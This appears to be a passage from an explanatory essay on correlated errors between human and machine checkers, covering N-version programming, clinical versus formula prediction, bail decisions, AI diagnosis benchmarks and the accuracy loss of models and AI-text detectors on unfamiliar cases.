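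Arbuzov gives the example of a panel of twelve judges whose lasting biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their verdicts reduces those biases only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. But it cuts occasion noise to 29% of one member's, so the panel's verdicts are much more repeatable than one judge's and still almost as biased. An organisation could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

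### The chance that two checkers miss the same case

Many checks end in a yes or no, not an estimate. If a flag from either checker stops a payment, a fraud gets through only when both miss it. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) derive the chance that two language models both accept the same false claim. The same algebra applies to an analyst and a fraud model.

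Consider only the dangerous cases. Let M₁ be 1 when the first checker misses a case and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ in the same way for the second checker. The average of M₁ is the first checker's miss rate, p₁, and its standard deviation is √(p₁(1 − p₁)). The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the chance of a joint miss. The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, p₁p₂. The error correlation r is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

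chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. The table uses miss rates of 10% and 5%.

| Error correlation | Both miss | Share of the better checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 (lowest possible) | 0% | 100% |
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
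| 0.69 (highest possible) | 5% | 0% |

The joint miss rate cannot exceed 5%, which is the better checker's own miss rate. The correlation cannot reach 1, because the two checkers miss different numbers of cases. With these miss rates its maximum is 0.69, reached when the weaker checker catches none of the better one's misses.

Accuracy and independence can substitute for each other. If the first checker misses 10% of frauds, an independent second checker who misses 24% would leave 2.4% undetected. That is slightly less than would remain with a second checker who misses only 5% but whose errors correlate with the first one's at 0.3. Lower accuracy can also offset the gain from independence, so choosing a checker only because it is different can backfire. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the error correlation fell but the rate of joint errors hardly changed.

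A bank would also need many known frauds to tell whether the two checkers' errors are independent or correlated. Among 100 frauds, both checkers would miss the same one 0.5 times on average if their errors are independent, and two or three times if their errors correlate at 0.3. Even with that correlation, the bank would see no joint misses about 8% of the time.

### Repeated and scattered misses in 100 dangerous cases

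Suppose that 100 fraudulent payments reach the invented bank, and a flag from any checker stops a payment.

| Checkers | Each misses | All miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of a model that always misses the same 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three independent people | 30 | about 3 |
| Two independent people | 30 | 9 |
| Two people whose errors correlate at 0.3 | 30 | about 15 |

Three people who are each far less accurate than the model will together miss far fewer frauds than it does, provided that their errors are independent. If two people's errors are modestly correlated, together they miss more frauds than the model does alone. Scattered errors therefore help only to the extent that they are independent. They may not be, since two people's misses can vary from day to day and still fall mostly on the same difficult cases.

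Such a correlation can arise without any contact between the two people. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a theory of why separately written programs fail together. Its key idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that some inputs are more difficult than others. For example, 20 of the 100 frauds might be hard, with each person missing 80% of them and 17.5% of the other 80. On any particular fraud, whether one person succeeds doesn't affect whether the other does. Each still misses 30 overall, but both miss 12.8 of the hard frauds and 2.5 of the easy ones, which produces the 15 in the table. In general, for two people like these, the chance that both miss a fraud is p², where p is each person's overall miss rate, plus the variance in difficulty across frauds (here 0.09 + 0.0625).

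A third person of the same kind would reduce the joint misses only to about 11, nearly all of them hard frauds. For the same reason, how much an analyst adds to the model depends on her miss rate on the ten frauds the model always misses, not on her overall miss rate. If she misses 30% of those ten, as she does in general, three get through, but if they are hard for people too and she misses 80%, eight get through.

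The number of errors also depends on how the bank combines the verdicts. When any flag stops a payment, independence reduces misses but increases false alarms. If three independent people each wrongly flag 5% of the 9,900 safe payments, together they flag about 1,410, whereas three copies of a model with the same false-alarm rate all flag the same 495. Requiring two flags out of three would cut the people's false alarms to about 72 but raise their misses from about 3 to 22. To keep misses near 3, the bank must therefore investigate many more safe payments.

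One advantage of repeated errors is that a single correction can remove them all. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that safety engineers treat hardware failures as random and software failures as systematic. A component may fail because of radiation, but a fault in a program's design persists until someone changes the design. If the bank learns why its model misses those ten frauds, it may be able to fix them all at once, which it could not do for an analyst's occasional lapses. To find them, though, someone must first audit a sample of the payments the model passed.

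### Programs written separately that fail together

A second copy of a program contains the same faults as the first, so some engineers proposed having separate teams write different programs to the same specification and choosing the output by vote. This method, N-version programming, would be very reliable if independently written programs also failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

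Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared every output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. They counted any difference in a program's 241 outputs as a failure.

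Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if programs with their individual failure rates had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

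Some of the faults were simple gaps in reasoning. The program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. This made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, and the first failed every time the second did. Programs can also fail together without sharing a fault. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that many joint failures came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the programs. Two checkers could likewise pass the same fraud for different reasons, so comparing their explanations might not reveal the overlap.

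In the experiment, voting reduced failures substantially, but by much less than the theory predicts for independent programs. According to the reply, a single program failed on an average of 0.07% of cases and a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%, a reduction of about 17-fold. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply a figure nearer 0.0001% for the vote.

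Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. Their critics objected that more disciplined development would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had not tested their own programs for independence, and that a NASA-led group using a more disciplined method reached the same result with 20 other programs. Butler and Finelli argue more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

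Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents wrote 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Taking the majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues traced many joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had not thought the same specification was to blame for the joint failures in their own experiment. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar lack of independence on 224 other programming problems. Voting among five programs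 achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

### When a person can safely use an AI of unknown quality

The formulas so far require error rates and a correlation, which nobody knows at first for a new model or a new kind of fraud. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person without this information can be sure of benefiting from an AI's forecasts. In their basic model, a person forecasts some quantity and then sees the AI's forecast of it. She knows how accurate she is and how closely the AI's forecasts track her own, which is easy to find out. She does not know how closely they track the truth, only that their covariance with it is positive and above some minimum. A way of using the AI is safe if it lowers her expected squared error for every level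 of AI quality she considers possible.

She starts from her own forecast and adds the AI's forecast multiplied by a small weight b, with both forecasts measured from an average of zero. The effect on her squared error is:

change in squared error = b² × (variance of the AI's forecasts) − 2b × (covariance of the AI's forecasts with the gap between the truth and her forecast)

The first term is the error added by the AI's variability, and the second is the error removed by correcting her mistakes. When b is small, b² is much smaller, so the second term outweighs the first as long as the covariance is positive. If her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the covariance must be positive, and giving the AI some weight is safe.

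Positively correlated errors reduce that covariance, because the AI tends to be too high when she is too high. Byun and Wilder prove that a safe positive weight then exists if and only if:

largest possible covariance of the two errors < (smallest possible covariance of the AI's forecasts with the truth) × (share of the variance in her forecasts that is error)

For example, suppose the truth and the AI's forecasts each have a variance of 1, and the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5. Her own squared error is 0.40, and error makes up 40% of the variance in her forecasts. If her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated, she can be sure of reducing her squared error to 0.36. If the worst case she considers is a correlation of about 0.24, she can be sure of reducing it only to 0.39. If the worst case is about 0.47, she can't be sure of any reduction.

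The condition is easier to meet when the person is less accurate. Byun and Wilder therefore regard reliance on an AI with correlated errors as a step towards automation, because the gain comes more from the person's inaccuracy than from any complementary strength. They also prove that the problem disappears if the person knows the AI's quality, because she can then benefit from any information in its forecasts that hers lack. The obstacle is the combination of shared errors and not knowing the AI's quality, so outcome data on its past forecasts would be useful even if its errors stayed the same. Their guarantee is also strict, and someone willing to act on a best guess about the AI's quality, and risk being wrong, could use the AI more often.

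People's forecasting errors were positively correlated with those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, on two sets of questions. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events and data, and 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments.

The very high correlation may overstate shared misjudgement, because unpredictable outcomes raise the correlation between forecast errors even when forecasters share no flaw in reasoning. If two forecasters both reasonably give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 70 percentage points in the same direction, though neither has made a mistake. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that a forecaster would get on yes-or-no questions by always answering 50%, so the near-perfect correlation may be due in large part to this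 unusual dataset. The more modest survey result is probably a better guide to shared misjudgement, because its forecasters predicted the size of an effect rather than a single yes-or-no event.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors more complementary by changing the instructions, for example by telling the models to correct for likely human mistakes or to reason differently from people. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and question set made the correlation negative. It asked for deliberately contrarian predictions of the survey results, and combining these with the human predictions reduced the squared error by about 6%. In a separate test, they fitted a combination of human and AI forecasts on some topics and applied it to one they had left out. Its performance varied considerably from topic to topic, so an error correlation measured on familiar cases may not hold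 on unfamiliar ones.

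## Comparisons on past cases: courts, clinics and diagnosis

Researchers can test Meehl's case for formulas by comparing how well a formula and a person predict the same outcomes, with those outcomes withheld from both. They have done this with parolees, psychiatric patients, students, defendants awaiting trial and, most recently, patients with puzzling illnesses. Formulas and models usually do at least as well as people. In the courts that economists have studied most closely, many of the judges' errors also follow a pattern, which suggests that human error isn't just random.

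### From parole points to 136 studies

The sociologist Ernest Burgess published the earliest known comparison in 1928, working with the Illinois parole board. He listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, offence and whether he had ever held a job, and gave one point for each fact that favoured success on parole. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with 16 points or more committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared a cutoff of ten points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists.

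| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Ten points or more | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the points gave a prediction for every man. This should have helped the psychiatrists, because they could skip the hardest cases. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give a little different account, in which three psychiatrists were slightly better than the points at predicting successes and much worse at predicting failures.

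A 1943 study gave people a larger advantage in information. College counsellors predicted new students' grades, and their predictions were compared with those of an equation that used an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, several other test results and an eight-page personal form, and they interviewed each student. They did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

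*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies of health and human behaviour. In each study, the clinicians and the formula made predictions about the same people. The clinicians had all the information the formula had, and in most studies they had more. Formulas were still about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl, who had published a first count in 1996, called a study a clear win if the gap was equivalent to at least about 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, eight favoured the clinicians and 64 were ties. In other analyses of the same studies, the share of clear wins was as low as 33% for formulas and as high as 16% for clinicians.

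Recht gives a similar breakdown for a second large review, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006).

| Review | Formula clearly better | About equal | People clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 136 studies | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 48 comparisons | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Summaries of the 2006 review differ in what they count, but formulas are more accurate in each. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* describes the review as covering 67 studies, with formulas 13% more accurate overall and 17% more accurate for violence and crime.

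In around half of the studies, people did about as well as the formula. Grove and Meehl count these ties in the formula's favour because it is usually cheaper, which is reasonable for an organisation choosing a method but doesn't make the formula more accurate. The clinicians' experience made little or no difference. Weighted sums beat the unweighted sums that Burgess used, which is some evidence against tallying, at least for problems of this sort.

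Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which clinicians reliably outperform statistical methods, but the eight studies in which clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common. They attributed these results to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. If the extra information was responsible, contextual judgement worked in those cases as its defenders say it does, but eight scattered studies are too few to show when to expect this.

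### Checklists that leave room for discretion

Forensic psychologists, who assess offenders and patients for courts and hospitals, often use structured professional judgement, a method that falls between a formula and free judgement. The assessor goes through a checklist of risk factors that research has linked to violence and records which ones are present. She then considers how much each matters for this person and decides on an overall rating herself. An actuarial tool instead adds up the items and converts the total into a probability.

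This final use of discretion does not seem to reduce accuracy. Palo Alto University cites a 2008 survey of 113 studies in which assessors' overall ratings predicted violence about as well as actuarial tools did. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues combined 31 studies containing 45,673 judgements of risk and found that the total scores from assessment tools predicted reoffending better than unstructured judgement did. The most likely explanation is that most of the benefit of structure comes from making every assessor consider the same relevant facts. These results don't show that discretion improves accuracy, but it can serve other purposes. An assessor who understands why and in what circumstances a man might become violent can suggest ways to prevent it that can't be worked out from a total score.

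None of the tools is very accurate. Across 73 samples totalling 24,827 people, only 41% of those classed as high risk by tools for predicting violent offending later committed a violent offence, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not. The published figures may also overstate the tools' accuracy, because studies by a tool's own designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did.

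### The missing outcomes of people in jail

Bail decisions offer a much larger test of human judgement. A judge must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Courts record whether released defendants come back, but they have no such record for defendants kept in jail, so the decision being studied determines which outcomes can be seen. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, and banks have it too with the payments they block.

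Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of these, or 20%, fail to appear. She jails the other 40, partly for reasons that the record omits, such as how they behaved in court. A researcher who assumes that these 40 also carry a 20% risk will expect eight of them to fail to appear if an algorithm releases them. But if the judge's reasons were good and half of the 40 would have failed to appear, there would be 20 failures. The algorithm would then look much safer than it is, because the researcher's assumption ignores what the judge knew beyond the record.

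Some researchers accept this weakness. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of sentencing in Virginia that assumed jailed people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same risk score. The study's results are tentative because they depend on this assumption.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a better way to compare judges with an algorithm, using only outcomes that the court observed. In their data, chance determined which judge a defendant faced, and some judges were more lenient than others. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom fail to appear, while a strict judge releases 80 of another 100, 15 of whom fail to appear. Since the two groups should be alike, the researchers can compare the strict judge's choice of ten extra people to jail with an algorithm's.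 The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the 90 whom the lenient judge released. If six of those ten were among the 18 who failed to appear, 12 failures remain among 80 released defendants, three fewer than under the strict judge.

The method doesn't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues simulated results for them under a range of assumptions about how much the unrecorded facts mattered. Judges might also have had aims other than preventing missed hearings and new offences. Bail was a good choice for limiting this problem because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. In sentencing, a judge may knowingly imprison a low-risk offender as punishment, and a researcher would be wrong to count that as a prediction error.

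Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used the same records but assumed less about what the judges wanted. His test checks for combinations of decisions that accurate predictions could not explain, however strict or lenient the judge. Suppose a judge releases defendants of one type, 40% of whom fail to appear, and jails defendants of another type. Suppose also that outcomes under more lenient judges show that at most 25% of those she jailed would have failed to appear. She could then reduce failures by jailing some of the first group and releasing the same number of the second. Her choices make sense only if she has misjudged the risks or cares about the difference between the two types for its own sake. The test therefore still needs an assumption about which characteristics could affect a judge's aims.

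### What bail judges get wrong

In the simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, following the model instead of the judges could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The gains remained after the researchers allowed for judges who might want to spare defendants with jobs or families.

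Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The test detects only mistakes that no permissible aim could explain, so the other judges may not predict well either. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's improved results where the systematic mistakes occurred. Whether replacing all their decisions improved results depended on how one weighs jailing against misconduct.

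In the mistakes that Kleinberg and colleagues found, judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release a high-risk defendant when the charge was minor, and they tended to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that this is availability bias, the tendency to overweight whatever comes to mind most easily. The charge is the most prominent fact at a bail hearing, while a long history of missed court dates may be on a later page of the file.

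Dhami and Ayton (2001) found in an experiment that a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants, although judges say they weigh many factors. Dhami later found the same in records from two British courts. If many judges rely on the same few facts, they are likely to be wrong about the same defendants.

Bail judges are also inconsistent. When Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges, the stricter ones jailed extra people from all levels of predicted risk, not just the next riskiest defendants. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions also did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves, as in the experiment with clinicians that Kahneman and Klein describe. Such a model keeps the judges' shared habits but removes most of their inconsistency, so its advantage is good evidence of noise in their decisions, in addition to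 the systematic error indicated by the link with the charge.

The model in this study was a large set of decision trees built for research. Most of the tools courts use are older and simpler, and a review of six pretrial tools found AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.73. One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment, scores nine factors. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared its recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them, in cases where the only decision was whether to require cash bail and how much. The tool misclassified more defendants than the judges did and raised more false alarms. A formula's advantage in one study therefore does not carry over to every formula courts might use.

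### Recidivism predictions in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties by giving people and a formula the same short description of a defendant. Dressel and Farid (2018) found that members of the public recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The result attracted attention because the participants had no legal training.

However, the participants learned immediately after each prediction whether they had been right, which judges do not. Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and found much the same result under the original conditions, but people did much worse than the algorithms when they received no feedback. Feedback would teach participants how common reoffending is and let them adjust their predictions, so Dressel and Farid's result probably reflects some learning during the task. The algorithms also outperformed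 people when Lin and colleagues provided more risk factors, which suggests that the extra information was more useful to a method that weighs it consistently.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to another way these experiments overstate human accuracy. The descriptions contain only relevant facts, always in the same format. A real judge also reads police reports and victims' statements, watches the defendant, and must decide how much of this to ignore. On the other hand, the participants were not judges and could learn nothing about a defendant beyond the description. The laboratory results are therefore more useful for showing how conditions alter human accuracy than for ranking judges against software.

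### Diagnosis with current AI

In all of these comparisons, people and formulas give a yes or no, or a number, based on information that somebody else has chosen. Diagnosis is more open-ended, because a doctor has to consider thousands of diseases and decide what to ask and which tests to order. Meehl left open-ended questions like these to clinicians, so software that diagnosed well would be doing more than he ever claimed formulas could.

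Microsoft published a test of this kind in *Science* in October 2026. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that each begin with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI types questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and releases only the findings requested. If the file lacks a test result, the model makes up a plausible one, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A second language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts a diagnosis that would lead to largely the same treatment. When physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the second model on only five.

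Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to wasteful spending, and the fifth checks the quality of the work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without these roles, the same language model fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of tests and fees. MAI-DxO began by asking about toxic substances within the patient's reach, the simulated patient admitted drinking the sanitiser, and the system reached the right diagnosis for $795. People are supposed to be better than AI at discovering particular circumstances like this one.

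Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of the *Science* study. On the very hard journal cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while generalist physicians were right 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The gap on the journal cases is partly due to the choice of doctors. The 2025 version used 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, whereas a real hospital would send many such patients to specialists. The journal also chose the cases for their difficulty and teaching value. None of the patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so the exercise could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease that wasn't there. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary work, and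 the system's lead on them is smaller but still large.

The language models may also have already read the published answers. Nori and colleagues kept back the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older ones. Memory therefore explains little of its success. But as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, a simulation does not show what would happen to patients, and Microsoft has not yet reported the hospital study it planned.

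Another study in *Science*, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), had a similar result. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital gave an OpenAI reasoning model a series of diagnostic tasks, some of which used the records of real patients whom the emergency department had already treated. The model matched the doctors and often outperformed them. It worked only from text, without images, sounds or the patient's manner.

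### What past cases leave out

Most of these comparisons draw their test cases from the same setting as the cases used to build the formula, so they provide little evidence about distribution shift. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that researchers cannot yet confidently predict how criminal-justice tools would perform outside the places where they have been tested. The 56 newest journal cases are only a weak test of shift, because a disease usually produces the same symptoms in 2025 as it did in 2017.

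These comparisons also don't measure the effect of workload. The physicians in the 2025 version of Microsoft's study had no time limit and spent about 12 minutes on each case. Bail judges do work under pressure, but their records don't separate the effect of a long list of hearings from everything else that makes decisions differ. Measuring the effect of workload requires having the same people judge similar cases under light and heavy loads.

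The value of private information, which a clinician has and a formula lacks, is harder to assess because records of past cases contain only what someone thought worth recording. Many of the clinicians in the 136 studies had more information than the formula, but it seldom made them more accurate. They fell further behind when the information included a clinical interview, perhaps because a vivid impression can draw attention away from duller facts that predict better. But we can learn little from an average over ordinary cases about the value of a rare fact as decisive as Meehl's broken leg. Even Microsoft's gatekeeper relies on doctors' earlier work, since it answers from the write-up of a patient they had already examined, tested and diagnosed.

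## Tests on unfamiliar cases: how models and people lose accuracy

Some studies, unlike most comparisons in courts and clinics, deliberately test models, and sometimes people, on new kinds of cases. Models often lose much of their accuracy in these tests, and their scores may not show this loss. People lose accuracy too, and whether they are still more accurate than a model depends on their experience and on the model.

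### How researchers test a shift

There are three common methods:

- Later years. Researchers train a model on older cases and test it on newer ones.
- Other sites or subjects. They leave one hospital, topic or type of fraud out of the training data and test the model on that.
- Altered inputs. They change a case in a way that should not affect the answer. For example, *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) gives seven language models 240 clinical cases in a clean version and again with changes such as colloquial wording, emotional language or events in a different order.

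Testing on later years comes closest to real use, but many things change at once, so it is hard to tell which of them lowered accuracy. Altering the input isolates one change, though that change may not matter in practice. Some alterations even help the model. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used a small language model to lightly rewrite AI-written text so that it would seem more human. Every detector tested did at least as well on the rewritten text, because the rewriting left traces of its own. Even before any rewriting, one detector was close to guessing on one of the two text collections (an AUROC of 0.525).

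To tell whether people cope better than a model with unfamiliar cases, a study must measure the accuracy of both before and after the shift. Suppose a fraud model falls from 90% to 78% correct when a new scam appears, and an analyst falls from 80% to 75%. The model has lost 12 percentage points and the analyst only 5, but the model is still more accurate. Many studies report only the model's accuracy before and after the shift.

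### Why a model can be confident and wrong

Detectors of AI-written text often encounter unfamiliar text, because people keep using new language models to write about new subjects. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a detector on nine types of text and tested it on a tenth, repeating this so that each type was left out of training once. People wrote half of the 10,000 test texts. The detector put the probability of machine authorship at 5% or less, or at 95% or more, for 99.4% of all the texts, but only 69% of these near-certain judgments were right. Nearly all the mistakes were among the 3,019 human texts, out of 5,000, that the detector gave at least a 95% chance of being machine-written.

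Training makes this kind of error likely because it pushes the model's scores for known texts close to 0 or 1, and it includes no unfamiliar texts that would teach the model to give a middling score. Suppose that the machine-written texts in the training data are the more polished ones. The model adds up signs of polish and converts the total, s, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A total of 3 gives 95%, and a total of 6 gives 99.8%. A scientific abstract by a careful human author may be more polished than anything in the training data, and its score will then be even more extreme. The score measures only how strongly a text shows the signs the model has learned, so it can be close to 1 even when those signs no longer indicate that a machine wrote the text.

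AUROC can hide the problem because it measures only ranking. If most human texts score 0.96 and most machine texts score 0.999, the ranking is nearly perfect, but a threshold of 0.95 flags both. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.934 across the ten unfamiliar types. But when Shen and colleagues set the threshold for each type so that the detector flagged only 1% of human texts, it caught an average of 59% of machine texts, ranging from 27% to 87% across types. Even these results are optimistic, because setting such a threshold requires texts of known authorship from the new type.

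Detectors lost more accuracy when tested on a different data collection from the one they were trained on. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector trained on peer reviews caught 99.9% of AI-written reviews but only 3% of the machine texts in a mixed collection. Training on several collections at once did not eliminate this loss. Adding a few examples of the new type helped more. With ten human and ten machine texts to adapt to, a combined detector caught an average of 69% of machine texts, up from 59%. If fraud models behave similarly, twenty confirmed cases from a new scam could be more useful to a bank than thousands more old ones.

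A shift can also produce misses instead of false alarms. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that sorts peer reviews of research papers into human-written, human-written but polished by a language model, and fully AI-written. The detector relies partly on how different language models tend to raise the same points about a paper, while human reviewers raise more varied ones.

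| Test reviews | Share of AI-written reviews caught (recall) | Share of AI alerts that are real (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Same models and instructions as in training | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| New models | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| New models and new instructions | 0.65 | 0.96 |

The detector missed 9 out of 100 AI-written reviews before the shift and 35 after both changes, but when it flagged a review as AI-written, it was still reliably correct. It tended to put doubtful reviews in the polished category. A conference that checked only the flagged reviews would therefore not notice the extra misses. The detector lost accuracy when the language models that wrote the reviews changed, but it did as well on reviews from a medical-imaging conference as on those from the machine-learning conferences it had trained on, although the imaging papers also centred on machine learning.

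In live use, nobody has the true labels. Duarte and colleagues found that their detector classed 5% of reviews for a 2026 conference as fully AI-written, while a rival detector classed 24% as such. The lower figure could mean their detector was missing reviews by newer models, as it did in the test, or that the rival was raising false alarms. Without reviews of known authorship, there is no way to tell which explanation is correct.

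### Losing more accuracy and being less accurate

Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that simple models suit changing conditions better than complex ones, for reasons similar to Gigerenzer and Brighton's. In the first of two tests on later years, Lukas trained several models on 75,088 loans that the American lender LendingClub issued in 2011 and 2012, then tested them on loans from 2015 and 2016. The AUROC of a large neural network fell from 0.720 to 0.681. A regression that used eight facts, such as income and credit score, improved by 0.020, to at least 0.694, so it changed less than the network and was more accurate on the later loans.

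The second test measured how well the models predicted deaths among intensive-care patients, using data from 68,546 stays between 2008 and 2019. The hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes during this period. The table gives each model's AUROC.

| Model | 2008–14 (training period) | 2015–16 (code change) | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, all numerical data | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
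| Regression, nine facts | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |

The network's score fell by 0.194 and the regression's did not fall, but the network was still slightly better in both later periods. Lukas rates the regression as better because the criterion is the smaller drop. That criterion makes sense for someone who needs to know in advance how well a model will work, since a hospital that relied on the figure of 0.954 would have been badly misled. But a hospital choosing between the two models in 2017 would have ranked patients' risks more accurately with the network.

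The drop also overstates the effect of the shift. The network scored 0.954 on its training period, and Lukas describes no separate sample of stays from those years that the network had not seen. A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it memorises peculiarities of its training cases and then does worse on any new cases, even from the same year. Suppose the network had scored 0.78 on unseen stays from 2008–14. Overfitting would then account for 0.174 of the 0.194 drop and the shift for only 0.020. A regression with nine facts and many thousands of stays is unlikely to overfit much, so its steady score suggests that the link between those facts and death changed little. The two models also used different information, which may explain some of the network's remaining advantage.

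The choice of criterion also affects Lukas's wider survey of 15 fields. Lukas classes ten of them as changing or short of data, and counts the simple model as the winner in eight of those ten. If the winner is instead the model with the better result after the shift, the simple model still leads, but by much less, with six wins to the complex model's three and one tie. The survey is exploratory, and its results come from studies that used different measures.

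### What counts as unfamiliar for a person

Researchers can, in principle, compare a new case with a model's training data, but people have no comparable record of their experience and could not say exactly what it covers. An analyst who has never handled an investment scam may have read about confidence tricksters or have a relative who lost money to one. Two analysts with the same job and years of service can therefore find different cases unfamiliar.

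Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, get around this by measuring how hard people find each kind of case. They used existing data in which people and models had to identify objects in photographs that researchers had blurred, faded or distorted in other ways. There were 65 combinations of distortion and strength, each tested on four people. The accuracy of each person is first converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Each combination then gets a score:

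score = (average log-odds on distorted images − average log-odds on clear images) / standard deviation of the log-odds on clear images

For example, if people are right about 95% of clear images and 80% of blurred ones, the log-odds are 2.94 and 1.39. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.5 gives the blur a score of −3.1. A stronger blur that left people right half the time would score −5.9. This puts blur, noise and low contrast on one scale, although they share no physical unit. The scores fell into four groups, from clear or nearly clear images to images so degraded that people were only guessing. Xu and colleagues excluded the last group when comparing people with models.

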